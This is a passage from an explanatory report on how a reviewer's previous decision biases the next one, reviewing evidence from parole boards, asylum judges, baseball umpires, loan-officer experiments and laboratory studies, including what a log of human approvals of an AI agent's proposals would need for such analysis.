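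Glöckner admits that this requires a judge to guess how long a case will take, a fairly strong assumption. Without such guesses, a smaller decline still appeared when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original study did, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before.

Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole boards with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and found that the share of prisoners granted parole fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent within a session, roughly half the original decline. They suggest that the decline may be smaller because they included the cases at the end of each session. Lawyers did not explain the pattern, and the researchers saw little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length, so a case's position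 in the session probably still has some effect.

How the order arose is still unclear. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, which is hard to reconcile with an order based on lawyers' arrival times or one that put prisoners without lawyers last.

The dispute also matters for measuring the influence of the previous decision, because grouping similar cases can make rulings repeat even when one doesn't affect the next. In a session of nine cases where the three prisoners without lawyers go last, the success rates that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported would make a grant about 3 percentage points more likely after a grant than after a refusal, even if the judge ignored the previous ruling. A steady fall in the grant rate from 60 to 30 percent over ten cases would have about the same effect. Meier and colleagues report that grants tend to follow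 grants in these hearings, even after allowing for position in the session. This could be due to assimilation or to the grouping of prisoners.

### What a log of approvals needs

A log should record the exact order in which the reviewer decided the cases and what determined that order. Chen and colleagues left out asylum cases that shared a single time stamp, because they could not tell which came first. The log should also include postponed and withdrawn cases, since Glöckner's simulation shows how their absence can create a pattern. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit officers at a bank, documents its order well, reporting that an electronic system set the sequence of applications and the officers could not change it.

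The analyst also needs a measure of case quality that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision. In the bank study, the researchers tested whether loan repayment varied with the time of day, which would have suggested that riskier applications came up at certain hours. For an AI system's proposals, someone else could rate a sample in shuffled order, without seeing the reviewer's decisions. The analyst could then check whether good proposals tend to follow good ones, and whether β₁ stays the same when quality is held fixed. Crude ratings will leave some differences in quality unaccounted for, and these can still distort the result.

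Finally, the log must contain enough borderline cases. An analyst needs about 3,100 decisions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a coefficient of −0.05 at the usual significance level. If only one case in five is borderline and the bias affects no others, the coefficient for the whole log shrinks to −0.01, and the analyst needs about 78,000 decisions. Analysing only the borderline cases would reduce the required log to about 16,000 decisions, but the analyst must identify those cases from the independent ratings. Choosing them by the reviewer's own decisions could create false alternation, which is why Chen and colleagues leave out the current decision when they classify a judge as moderate.

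Few people will answer 16,000 requests from a coding agent, so an analyst would have to combine the logs of many users. Each user would have a different base rate and perhaps only a few dozen decisions, so both false repetition and false alternation would be serious risks.

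## Court and baseball records

Asylum judges and baseball umpires each decide hundreds or thousands of cases, so their records are long enough to avoid the worst errors that short records cause. Asylum cases reach a judge in nearly random order, but nobody knows which decisions were right. Researchers can check an umpire's calls against camera recordings of where each pitch went, but pitches do not come in random order because pitchers choose where to throw.

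### Asylum judges

To win asylum in the United States, people must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country for a reason such as religion or political opinion. If an immigration judge turns them down, the government can deport them, and some could face prison, torture or death. In *affirmative* cases the applicant came forward to ask for asylum, and in *defensive* cases the authorities caught the applicant, who is claiming asylum to fight removal. A hearing typically lasts several hours, and the average judge decides about two cases a day.

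Chen and colleagues studied 150,357 asylum decisions that 357 judges in 45 courts made between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted asylum in 29 percent of them. Each court assigns cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in the order they arrive, so a judge cannot hold back a weak case until after a strong one. The regression controls for the judge's usual grant rate for applicants of the same nationality and type, the judge's last five decisions, and the last five decisions by other judges in the same court.

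Across all the decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. This is a very small effect, and its margin of error (−1.1 to 0.1) just includes zero. Chen and colleagues then narrowed the sample in steps, and the effect grew each time:

| Decisions included | Number | Change in the chance of a grant after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | −0.5 points |
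| Only non-extreme judges | 80,733 | −1.1 points |
| Also, previous case on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 points |
| Also, both cases affirmative or both defensive | 23,990 | −3.3 points |

A judge counts as non-extreme if they grant between 20 and 80 percent of the other cases with the same nationality and type as the current one. A judge who refuses nearly everyone from a certain country has little room to alternate between granting and refusing. An earlier case should also matter more if it was recent and similar.

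The 3.3-point figure is unlikely to be due to luck, although it describes only 16 percent of the decisions and narrowing a sample repeatedly can produce a large number by chance. Its margin of error runs from about −4.8 to −1.7. The effect was also close to zero among the extreme judges and in pairs of different types, significantly different from the effect in the remaining cases. The evidence for the same-day step is weaker, because the effect was about twice as large within a day as from one day to the next, but that difference could be chance.

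The 3.3-point effect implies a reversal rate of 1.6 percent in the narrowest group, or about 380 decisions. Half of these would be cases where the applicant lost because the previous applicant had won, and half where the applicant won because the previous one had lost. For the whole sample, the rate is about 0.2 percent, or 340 decisions. Both totals are rough, but they are close enough to suggest that most of the effect was in the narrowest group.

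Nobody knows how many of these reversals were mistakes, because the records contain no independent verdict on who deserved asylum. The records can show that the order of cases changed some outcomes, but not that it made them worse.

Chen and colleagues also examined the effect of the previous two decisions together, using a smaller sample of 10,652 decisions. Judges who had just granted asylum twice were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant it again than judges who had just denied it twice. Compared with the same group, judges were 3.7 points less likely to grant asylum after a denial and then a grant, and 0.8 points less likely after a grant and then a denial, though the last difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The urn model predicts this order. But the gap between 5.5 and 3.7 could easily be due to chance, so the court records are only weak evidence that a streak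 matters more than a single grant.

### Similar cases, moderate judges and experience

Within the narrowest group, the effect was about three times as large when the two applicants came from the same country. A grant lowered the chance that the next applicant would get one by 2.0 percentage points if their nationalities differed and by 6.2 points if they matched. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges mentally group similar applicants, so that one brings the other to mind.

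Some of that gap may come from how Chen and colleagues grouped families. Judges nearly always give members of a family the same answer, so the researchers counted each family as one case. The records did not identify relatives, so the researchers inferred who was related from matching details, including the decision itself. Suppose two unrelated applicants from the same country have the same lawyer and appear one after the other. If the judge grants both, the researchers may mistake them for a family and merge them, which removes a repeated decision from the data. If the judge grants one and denies the other, they stay separate and count as an alternation.

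Chen and colleagues recognised this risk and defined a family more strictly than earlier researchers had. They argue that their definition misses some real families, which would add false repetition instead. They also point out that judges still alternated when the nationalities differed, which a wrongly identified family can hardly explain. But mistaken merging would happen in same-day pairs of the same nationality and type, where the effect was largest, so the 2.0-point figure is safer than the 6.2.

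Moderate judges, who grant between 30 and 70 percent of similar cases, were 6.8 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The other judges showed no effect. The urn model predicts more alternation among moderate judges, but it doesn't readily explain why the effect disappears so abruptly outside that range, since a judge who grants 25 percent of cases is not very different from one who grants 35 percent.

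The effect was smaller among experienced judges. Judges with up to eight years on the bench were 4.8 percentage points less likely to grant after a grant, compared with 1.6 points for those with more. Individual judges also showed a smaller effect later in their careers than earlier, so the difference isn't only due to the judges most prone to alternate leaving the job. Experienced judges may expect reversals as much as anyone, but read each case well enough, or trust their reading enough, that the expectation rarely affects their decisions. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that they understand randomness any better.

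### Other explanations for the court results

If strong and weak cases alternated, a judge who decided every case correctly would alternate too. The way courts assign cases makes such a pattern unlikely. A surge of strong claims affects all the judges in a court and would, if anything, hide alternation. Some cases leave the queue, for instance when an applicant withdraws or files on an additional issue, but these events often date back months and should be unrelated to the judge's previous decision. Chen and colleagues also checked the measurable signs of a strong case and found no alternation in them. They could not check what only the judge saw, such as how believable a witness was, but there is no obvious reason for believable and unbelievable witnesses to alternate.

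Asylum judges have no official quota. A self-imposed quota would not explain the results well either, because the latest decision still affects the next one when the number of grants in the last five decisions is the same. This also counts against the idea that judges are still learning how strict to be.

A wish to look even-handed is harder to rule out, because the Attorney General supervises immigration judges. The court records cannot be used to test this explanation or, for the reasons given earlier, to distinguish the gambler's fallacy from contrast.

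### Baseball umpires

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at the pitcher's throw, the umpire behind home plate must call it a *strike* or a *ball*. It is a strike if it passed through the strike zone, a space above the plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of the chest. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. The rules define the zone, so every call has a right answer.

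Chen and colleagues used about 1.5 million called pitches from the 2008 to 2012 Major League Baseball seasons. The 127 umpires called 31 percent of them strikes and were right 87 percent of the time. The tracking system measured each pitch's location to within a square centimetre. The regression controls for that location, whether the pitch was inside the strike zone, and its speed, curve and spin. Nothing else should matter under the rules, so if the previous call still predicts the current one, the umpire is making errors.

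The table gives the change in the chance of a strike call, in percentage points. The last three columns cover only consecutive called pitches, with no swing in between. Ambiguous pitches passed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, and obvious ones were near its centre or at least six inches outside it. Umpires called 60 percent of the ambiguous pitches and 99 percent of the obvious ones correctly.

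| Previous calls | All called pitches | Consecutive | Consecutive, ambiguous | Consecutive, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, compared with ball | −0.9 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| Two strikes, compared with two balls | −1.3 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| Ball then strike, compared with two balls | −1.0 | −1.9 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| Strike then ball, compared with two balls | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

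The effect of the previous call is 10 to 15 times larger on ambiguous pitches than on obvious ones. This is the best evidence from any workplace record that the previous decision matters mainly in borderline cases, because a pitch's distance from the edge of the strike zone can be measured in inches, while an asylum file has no comparable measure of how close the case is.

Most of the influence comes from the latest call. On consecutive pitches, a ball followed by a strike had nearly the same effect on the next call as two strikes, and the difference could be due to chance. In the full sample, the extra effect of a second strike was clear but small.

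By the reversal formula, an umpire's previous call changed roughly one call in every two games. Umpires in this sample made about 16 wrong calls per game, so nearly all of their mistakes had other causes.

The order of the pitches does not explain the pattern. After a called strike, the next called pitch was slightly more likely to be a true strike, which would make umpires more likely to repeat their previous call. Once the researchers controlled for location in detail, the previous call no longer predicted where the pitch went. Differences between umpires matter much less than differences between judges, because umpires' strike rates vary by only about one percentage point.

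### Make-up calls

Baseball fans explain alternating calls as make-up calls, in which an umpire who has just called a doubtful strike calls the next close pitch a ball. If make-up calls were the cause, the alternation should be strongest after wrong or doubtful calls.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse. After calling a strike, umpires were 1.8 percentage points less likely to call the next pitch a strike if the first call was correct, but only 0.7 points less likely if it was wrong. The drop was 1.8 points when the first pitch was obvious and 1.2 when it was ambiguous. When the first pitch was ambiguous, the drop was 1.4 points after a correct call and 0.8 after a wrong one.

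This test is limited because umpires got no official verdict on their calls during the game, so they did not always know when they had made a mistake. They did have the batter's reaction and the crowd noise as clues, and they could surely tell an obvious pitch from a close one. Umpires have no reason to feel guilty about calling a strike on a pitch down the middle, yet they were still less likely to call a strike next.

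The researchers also looked at what happens when the teams switch between batting and fielding. An umpire who wanted to treat both teams equally might give the new batter the same call as the last batter, but the researchers found no sign of this. Make-up calls may still happen occasionally, but they cannot be the main cause.

These results do not distinguish the gambler's fallacy from contrast, because contrast and the graded version of the gambler's fallacy both predict a stronger reaction to a pitch down the middle. A wish to look fair to spectators may also play a small part, since the effect was about a fifth larger in front of the biggest crowds, though this difference was only marginally significant.

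### The count of balls and strikes

A more serious objection concerns the *count*, the number of balls and strikes so far against the current batter. Every called strike adds one to the count, so a bias that depends on the count can look like a reaction to the previous call.

There is strong evidence that the count of balls and strikes biases umpires' calls. In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels (2014) analysed over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011 and found that umpires call a smaller strike zone when the batter has two strikes and a larger one when the batter has three balls. With two strikes, the chance of a strike call fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone.

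In the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?*, Green says that on some borderline pitches the most biased umpires go from a 50-50 chance of calling a strike to calling a ball practically every time. Green and Daniels at first took this bias as a reluctance to make the call that ends a batter's turn.

Guy Molyneux, writing for Baseball Prospectus, offered an explanation more favorable to umpires. With two strikes, pitchers usually throw outside the zone, and batters swing at anything close. If a batter lets a borderline pitch go, it was probably a ball, so an umpire who is unsure does best to call it one. Green and Daniels later adopted a similar view. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017) quotes their conclusion that umpires combine accurate expectations with what they see,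 roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Green told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that this makes umpires more accurate but also makes the zone change with the count, which the rules do not allow.

So an umpire can make fewer mistakes by departing from the rules. The influence of the previous call probably doesn't reduce mistakes in the same way, for two reasons.

Chen and colleagues control for every possible count, so their estimate relies on comparing pitches thrown at the same count after different calls. For example, when a batter has one called ball and one called strike, the umpire may have called either one first, but the count and any expectations based on it are the same. A count of no balls and one called strike adds nothing to the estimate, because it can only follow a strike. The controls would be inadequate if the count mattered much more on close pitches than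 on others, as Green and Daniels found. But Chen and colleagues also ran the regression on ambiguous pitches alone, where the count controls apply specifically to close calls, and the effect was larger.

The other reason is that a true strike was slightly more likely after a called strike, so an umpire who knew this would lean towards calling another strike. Umpires instead leaned towards calling a ball. They may have the wrong expectations about streaks even if their expectations about the count are accurate.

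The Korean baseball league handed all ball and strike calls to a machine in 2024, which allowed a check on the count effect itself. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, compared calls before and after the change, using more than a million pitches. On pitches near the edge of the zone, human umpires had been 6.1 points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Both differences disappeared under the machine. They should have remained if they had come from faulty measurements or from the pitches themselves. The same comparison would be a good test of the previous-call effect, but Cho and Lee looked at the count, the batter's reputation and the catcher's skill.

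### Independent checks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published reanalysis of either the asylum or the umpire estimates. The closest is *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), which uses 15,127 strings of six consecutive calls from Chen and colleagues' data to study how well theories predict people's sense of randomness. It also cites the original finding of alternation.

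Green and Daniels also found that umpires are reluctant to call two strikes in a row, which gives the umpire result some outside support. They used different statistical methods, so a simple error in the analysis is less likely. But their three seasons fall within the five that Chen and colleagues studied, so many of the pitches are the same.

The asylum result has no such support, and another finding about asylum decisions has been seriously challenged. In 2019, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that US immigration judges grant asylum less often on warmer days. Holger Spamann corrected errors in their paper, enlarged the sample and disputed the conclusion. Heyes and Saberian accepted many of his points but said their results were essentially unchanged. Roodman (2025) reviewed the exchange in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* and sided with Spamann.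 He concluded that the only viable explanation for the combined evidence was publication bias or some other selective reporting.

That dispute is about temperature and doesn't bear directly on the order of cases, but it shows that a small effect in asylum decisions can look convincing until someone else reanalyzes the data. Chen and colleagues' result is stronger in some ways, since it follows from a theory that makes several other predictions, and the umpires show the same pattern. Even so, the 0.5-point effect in the full asylum sample could easily disappear in a reanalysis, and it would be worth checking whether the larger figures hold up under a different way of identifying families.

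### Better accuracy without less bias

Umpires have improved a great deal since cameras began checking their work. In *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024) studied 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. Over those years, the strike zone the umpires called moved closer to the official one, and they applied its edges more consistently. But they called a slightly larger zone when the home team was pitching, and this bias stayed about the same. Of the biases linked to the count, the one in the zone's width shrank somewhat and the one in its height hardly changed.

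Flannagan and colleagues conclude that training people to be accurate does not necessarily make them less biased. They cite earlier work on sequences of calls but did not test whether the previous-call effect had changed. Chen and colleagues' figures give a little reason for optimism, since the effect was about 25 percent smaller for an umpire one standard deviation more accurate than average. But this compares different umpires, so it does not show that the effect shrinks as a given umpire improves.

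In *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB*, Post, Li and Zimmerman (2026) found that older, more experienced umpires were less accurate than younger ones in the same season, based on 18,682 games from 2015 to 2023. Age and experience are so closely linked among umpires that it is hard to tell which is responsible. The study measured accuracy and consistency, not alternation, so it doesn't contradict the finding that experienced asylum judges alternate less. But it is a reason not to assume that experience would reduce alternation in other jobs.

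### The 2026 challenge system

In Major League Baseball, the umpire still calls every pitch, but since 2026 the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately. An automated system then shows where the ball went and gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges up to 24 August, of which 53.6 percent succeeded. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reported a success rate of 54 percent for the full season.

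The system gives umpires an immediate, public verdict on some of their calls, which they lacked in the earlier records. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after a successful challenge with their calls after a failed one. When the machine had changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more willing to call strikes near the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game. When it had changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to become less willing, but that result was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues detected neither change at the start of the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small one.

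This sequence effect is different because the umpires were responding to a correction as well as to their own last call. It looks most like learning where to set the threshold for a strike. Their calls changed at the edge of the strike zone where the machine had found the mistake, with no clear change at the other three edges. An umpire who simply wanted to make things up to the pitcher would have had no reason to change calls at only that edge. Lee and colleagues caution that successful and failed challenges involve different pitches, so they cannot be sure that the correction itself caused the change.

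In other respects, the pattern resembles what Flannagan and colleagues found. Umpires made fewer mistakes on close pitches in 2026. For the most common type of fastball, they miscalled 20 percent of pitches near the edge of the strike zone, compared with an average of 27 percent from 2015 to 2025. The league also introduced a new definition of the zone in 2026, so the challenges may not account for all of the improvement. The count still influenced calls, with the zone widest at three balls and no strikes and narrowest at two strikes and no balls.

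Lee and colleagues did not test whether an umpire's own previous call still affects the next one. Such a test would have to specify whether the previous call means the umpire's original call or the final ruling. If an umpire calls a ball, the machine changes it to a strike, and the umpire then calls a strike on a similar pitch, the umpire has alternated, although the final rulings show a repetition. Lee and colleagues used the umpires' original calls, which they recovered by undoing the machine's changes.

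## Experiments with randomised order: loan officers and laboratory tasks

Researchers using court and baseball records have to argue that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits, whereas an experimenter can randomise the order. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper did this with bank loan officers in India, in an experiment published in 2015 on how pay affects the quality of lending decisions. Chen and colleagues later used part of the data to study the order of those decisions.

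### The loan-officer experiment

The 188 officers came from several commercial banks and had about ten years' experience on average. In each session, an officer read six files on a computer, in random order, and approved or rejected each one. The files were real applications for small-business loans that banks had already processed, so the experimenters knew the outcomes. A file counted as good if the bank had approved the loan and the borrower had not defaulted, and as bad if the bank had rejected the application or the borrower had defaulted. This measure is slightly rough, since some rejected applicants might have repaid.

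The officers knew that their decisions would not affect any real borrower, and they had no quota or time limit. Afterwards they received a summary of their overall accuracy, which their bank might see. The summary did not show the order of their decisions, so an officer had no reason to break up a streak for the sake of appearances.

The task was hard. Officers approved 78 percent of the good files and 62 percent of the bad ones, and their decisions were correct about 64 percent of the time. They would have done as well by approving every file, because about 65 percent of the files were good.

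The experimenters randomly assigned the officers in each session to one of three pay schemes. The table gives the pay in rupees, then how many percentage points the chance of an approval changed when the previous decision was an approval instead of a rejection. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30 and 70 percent of files in their other sessions under the same scheme.

| Pay scheme | Approving a good file | Approving a bad file | Rejecting a file | Effect, all officers | Effect, moderate officers |
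|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | −8.1 | −22.5 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | +1.0 | −5.3 |

Under flat pay, 2.6 percent of all decisions, and 9 percent of those by moderate officers, would have gone the other way without the influence of the previous decision. These effects are much larger than those for asylum judges and umpires, but the estimates are much less precise. Only 76 officers worked under flat pay, in 222 sessions, and the plausible range for the 8-point effect is about 2 to 14 points. Moderate officers made only a quarter of the flat-pay decisions, so the 23-point effect rests on fewer than 300 decisions and could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 points.

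Stronger incentives seem to have reduced the bias, but the evidence is not conclusive. If pay made no difference, gaps at least this large between the three schemes would appear about 7 percent of the time among all officers and 4 percent among moderate ones. Stronger incentives also did not remove the bias entirely, since moderate officers on the stronger scheme still showed a 5-point effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was equally large on the strongest scheme, but there it could be due to chance.

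The flat scheme was also peculiar because every rejection cost the officer 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues chose it to imitate the weak incentives that loan officers in India face. But an officer who wanted both the money and a respectable accuracy score might have approved most files and rejected one occasionally to look discerning. Having just rejected a file, such an officer would feel free to approve the next. This self-imposed quota of rejections would require no false belief about streaks. Chen and colleagues think quotas are an unlikely explanation because officers should have been keener to use them when accuracy paid more, but that argument doesn't apply to a quota meant to excuse all the other approvals.

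### Education, experience and time

The remaining comparisons combine all three pay schemes. Officers who spent longer on a file were less influenced by their previous decision. The regression estimates imply that an officer who spent one minute on the current file was about 13 percentage points less likely to approve it after an approval. The effect was about 7 points at two minutes and disappeared at a little over four. Officers spent an average of three and a half minutes on a file.

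Officers chose how long to read, so these figures don't prove that making someone read for longer would help. Those who read for longer may have been more careful to begin with. The stronger pay scheme may have worked partly by getting officers to read for longer, since they spent 3.7 minutes per file under it and 2.8 under flat pay. But they were hardly better at telling good loans from bad. The gap between their approval rates for good and bad files was 16 percentage points under the stronger scheme and 14 under flat pay.

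Experience seems to have reduced the bias, as it did among asylum judges. The regression implies that an officer with one year in banking was about 5.6 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one, while an officer with ten years showed almost no drop. Officers without a graduate education were 2.5 points less likely to approve after an approval. Those with one were 2 points more likely, but this effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for both differences is fairly weak. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least as large between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

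### Could the mix of files explain the alternation?

Although the order was random, the files in a session were not independent. The experimenters put four good files and two bad ones in each session, so after a good file, three of the other five files were good, and after a bad file, four of the other five were good. The bank later revised its records of which loans had gone wrong, but 85 percent of the sessions still had that mix. With that mix, the formula for fixed sets gives a coefficient of −0.20 for an officer who judged every file correctly, more than twice the size of the −0.08 that Chen and colleagues found under flat pay.

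The officers' poor accuracy makes this much less of a problem. Suppose an officer approves 78 percent of good files and 62 percent of bad ones and pays no attention to earlier decisions:

- After an approval, the previous file was good 71.6 percent of the time, so the current one is good 65.7 percent of the time.
- After a rejection, the previous file was good 53.7 percent of the time, so the current one is good 69.3 percent of the time.

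The current file is therefore 3.6 points less likely to be good after an approval. Since the officer approves good files only 16 points more often than bad ones, the chance of approval drops by 0.16 × 3.6, or about 0.6 points. The mix of files produces a coefficient of about −0.006. The result is the same using the approval rates under flat pay (86 percent of good files and 72 percent of bad ones). Chen and colleagues also controlled for whether the current file was good, which removes this effect. The estimate fell only from 8.1 points to 7.1.

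Some officers may also have guessed the mix. The experimenters had told them, truthfully, that about two thirds of a large pool of files were good. An officer who expected each batch of six to resemble the pool, as in the law of small numbers, would have looked for four good files and two bad ones. That expectation happened to be correct in this experiment.

Officers alternated least under the schemes that paid well for accuracy, even though an officer who had worked out the design would have gained most from it under those schemes. Better-educated officers also alternated less than the others, though they might have been quicker to spot the pattern.

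### A streak result that doesn't fit

The urn model predicts that after one approval and one rejection, the later decision should matter more. Among the loan officers it didn't. This table shows how much less likely they were to approve a file than after two rejections, in percentage points:

| Last two decisions | All officers | Moderate officers |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Approval, then rejection | 6.9 | 9.6 |
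| Rejection, then approval | 3.2 | 8.3 |

The model predicts the opposite of the observed difference between the two mixed pairs. That difference is barely statistically significant among all officers and could easily be chance among moderate officers. Chen and colleagues reasonably point to the small sample, but a quota or target would also produce the moderate officers' results, in which two approvals had a larger effect than one and the order of a mixed pair made little difference. So although the experiment is good evidence that officers alternated, it is rather weak evidence about why they did.

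### Watching outcomes arrive one at a time

Researchers can examine the cause more closely in the laboratory. In Gold and Hester's coin-flip experiment, the gambler's fallacy was much weaker when the coin "rested" for 24 minutes after a run of reds.

One possible reason is that the run had faded from the students' minds. In *The Role of Experience in the Gambler's Fallacy*, Barron and Leider looked at whether the fallacy depends on how much attention people pay to the latest outcomes. The same false belief can cause a large mistake or none, depending on how many past outcomes a person considers. Suppose a gambler imagines that spins are drawn without replacement from an urn of 15 red and 15 black balls, and the last 20 spins were half red and half black but ended in five reds. If the gambler thinks only of those five, the urn still holds 10 reds and 15 blacks, and black seems 60 percent likely.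 If the gambler thinks of all 20, five of each colour remain and the two colours seem equally likely.

In their experiment, 108 people predicted the colours of simulated roulette spins. One group predicted each spin in turn. The other two groups predicted only the eleventh spin, after seeing the first ten results either at one-second intervals or all at once. Barron and Leider compared predictions that followed the same ten results. The table shows how often people predicted that the last colour would come up again, so a rate well below 50 percent is evidence of the gambler's fallacy.

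| Length of the latest run | Predicted every spin | Watched one by one | Saw all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| 3 | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| 4 or more | 38% | 39% | 51% |

People who saw the results one at a time expected long runs to end, even if they had only watched, but those who saw the whole list at once did not.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. In an earlier study by Burns and Corpus, people imagined 100 roulette spins and learned that the last four had come up red, and 88 percent of them predicted black. Barron and Leider gave 36 people a written list of all 100 results, also ending in four reds, and 50 percent predicted black. The two groups were in different studies, but a gap of 38 points is hard to attribute to that difference.

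Attention probably doesn't fully explain the fallacy, because switching to a new coin also weakened it in Gold and Hester's experiment, even though the reds were just as recent. The students seem to have believed that the run of reds made black more likely on the next flip of that particular coin.

### Naming an outcome or giving a probability

Most of these experiments asked people to name the next outcome or bet on it. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, also asked for probabilities. Across five experiments, 750 people saw sequences of coloured balls. They committed the gambler's fallacy when naming the next colour, but showed no reliable sign of it when stating how likely each colour was. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the fallacy arises when people choose an answer, not when they judge probabilities. This would be a serious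 problem for the urn model, in which a reviewer rejects a case because of a mistaken probability.

Other researchers soon challenged that conclusion. van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reran the original analysis and got the same results. They then tried a simpler test: whether people expected the colour to change after the latest ball. By that test, the probabilities people gave also showed the fallacy, and more strongly after longer streaks. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, a separate reanalysis, also found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities, and showed that a version of Rabin and Vayanos's graded model accounts reasonably well for both kinds of answer.

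These reanalyses seem to restore support for the idea that the fallacy affects beliefs about probability, but they use the same data, so they aren't two independent confirmations. Van den Berg and colleagues also agree with Xiang and colleagues that naming an outcome is fundamentally different from giving a probability.

In *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, Bradley (2024) showed 201 people the results of 14 flips of a coin they knew was fair, then asked about the fifteenth. They tended to bet against the recent results when betting on heads or tails, but when the same people estimated how often heads would come up, they tended to expect the recent results to continue.

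Bradley's participants saw all 14 flips at once and still committed the gambler's fallacy when betting. So showing outcomes together probably weakens the fallacy but doesn't always remove it. Barron and Leider had 36 people in each group, so they might have missed a small effect.

Researchers who measure reviewers' expectations directly may find the gambler's fallacy if they ask whether the next case will be good or bad, but a weaker version or even the reverse if they ask for the chance that it will be good. The first question is closer to the reviewers' own task, which requires a yes-or-no answer.

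### Towards the last answer, away from the last item

In experiments on perception and taste, people's judgments often move both towards their previous answer and away from the previous thing they judged. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, describe a tasting experiment in which people called a sample sweeter if they had given the previous one a high rating, but less sweet if the previous one had really been sweeter. Similarly, when people guessed the prices of chairs, their guesses moved towards their last guess and away from the last chair's true price.

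To separate the two influences, researchers need a measure of each item that doesn't come from the person doing the judging. Huang and colleagues had one group of students rate the attractiveness of 88 men's faces from 1 to 8 and used the averages as each face's value. A different group of 25 women then rated 80 of the faces in random order, twice each. For each woman, the researchers estimated

rating = constant + *b* × (value of this face) + *c* × (previous rating) + *d* × (value of previous face) + error

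On average, *b* was 1.09, *c* was 0.21 and *d* was −0.23. The coefficient on the previous rating was positive for 24 of the 25 women, and the coefficient on the previous face was negative for all 25. In standard deviations, the pull towards the previous rating was 0.21 and the push away from the previous face was 0.11.

If two women see the same face and one rates it 5 while the other rates it 4, the woman who gave the 5 will rate the next face about 0.21 points higher. If both give a 4 but one of them saw a face whose value was a point higher, that woman will rate the next face about 0.23 points lower.

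The two influences usually occur together, because a better face gets a higher rating. A face whose value is one point higher gets a rating 1.09 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.23 points (0.21 × 1.09). But the face's higher value also lowers the next rating by 0.23 points. These effects cancel almost exactly, so an analyst who looked only at the value of the previous face would conclude that order had no effect.

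Drifting standards could also explain why the two coefficients nearly cancel. Suppose a woman rates generously for a few minutes and then strictly for a few. A high rating for an ordinary face then suggests that she is in a generous spell, so her next rating will tend to be high as well. If this drift makes *c* equal to 0.21, it also makes *d* equal to −0.23, even though neither the last face nor the last rating affects the next rating. The coefficients from this experiment are therefore not enough on their own to establish that both influences are real.

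An experiment by Pegors and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues summarise, largely avoids this problem. People rated the darkness of the hair in one picture and the attractiveness of the face in the next. They rated the face as more attractive after rating the hair as very dark. They rated it as less attractive when the face in the hair picture was attractive. Drifting standards of beauty can't explain these lower ratings, because nobody had rated the attractiveness of the earlier face.

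When Huang and colleagues told people the value of each face after they rated it, the push away from the previous face disappeared, but the pull towards the previous rating only weakened. The pull was also weaker when people spoke their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key. When faces alternated with ringtones, ratings still moved towards the previous rating but no longer away from the previous item.

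These results suggest that both influences can affect a single judgment because they arise at different stages. An attractive face makes the next one look plainer while the person is looking at it. The person then turns that impression into a number, using the previous number as an anchor. Pressing the same key again is also a little easier than choosing another.

Whether the pull toward the previous item or the push away from it is stronger depends on the task. In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, Chang, Kim and Cho (2017) had 16 people rate the same neutral photographs twice, once after a photograph that most people liked and once after one that most people disliked. The neutral photographs scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked ones, so in this task the pull was stronger than any push. Drift is an unlikely explanation because the experimenters decided which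 photograph came first.

Yes-or-no judgments can show the same bias towards repetition. In a study by Taubert and colleagues, people who judged faces as attractive or unattractive were more likely to say "attractive" when the previous face had been attractive. The effect was weaker when one face was upright and the other upside down.

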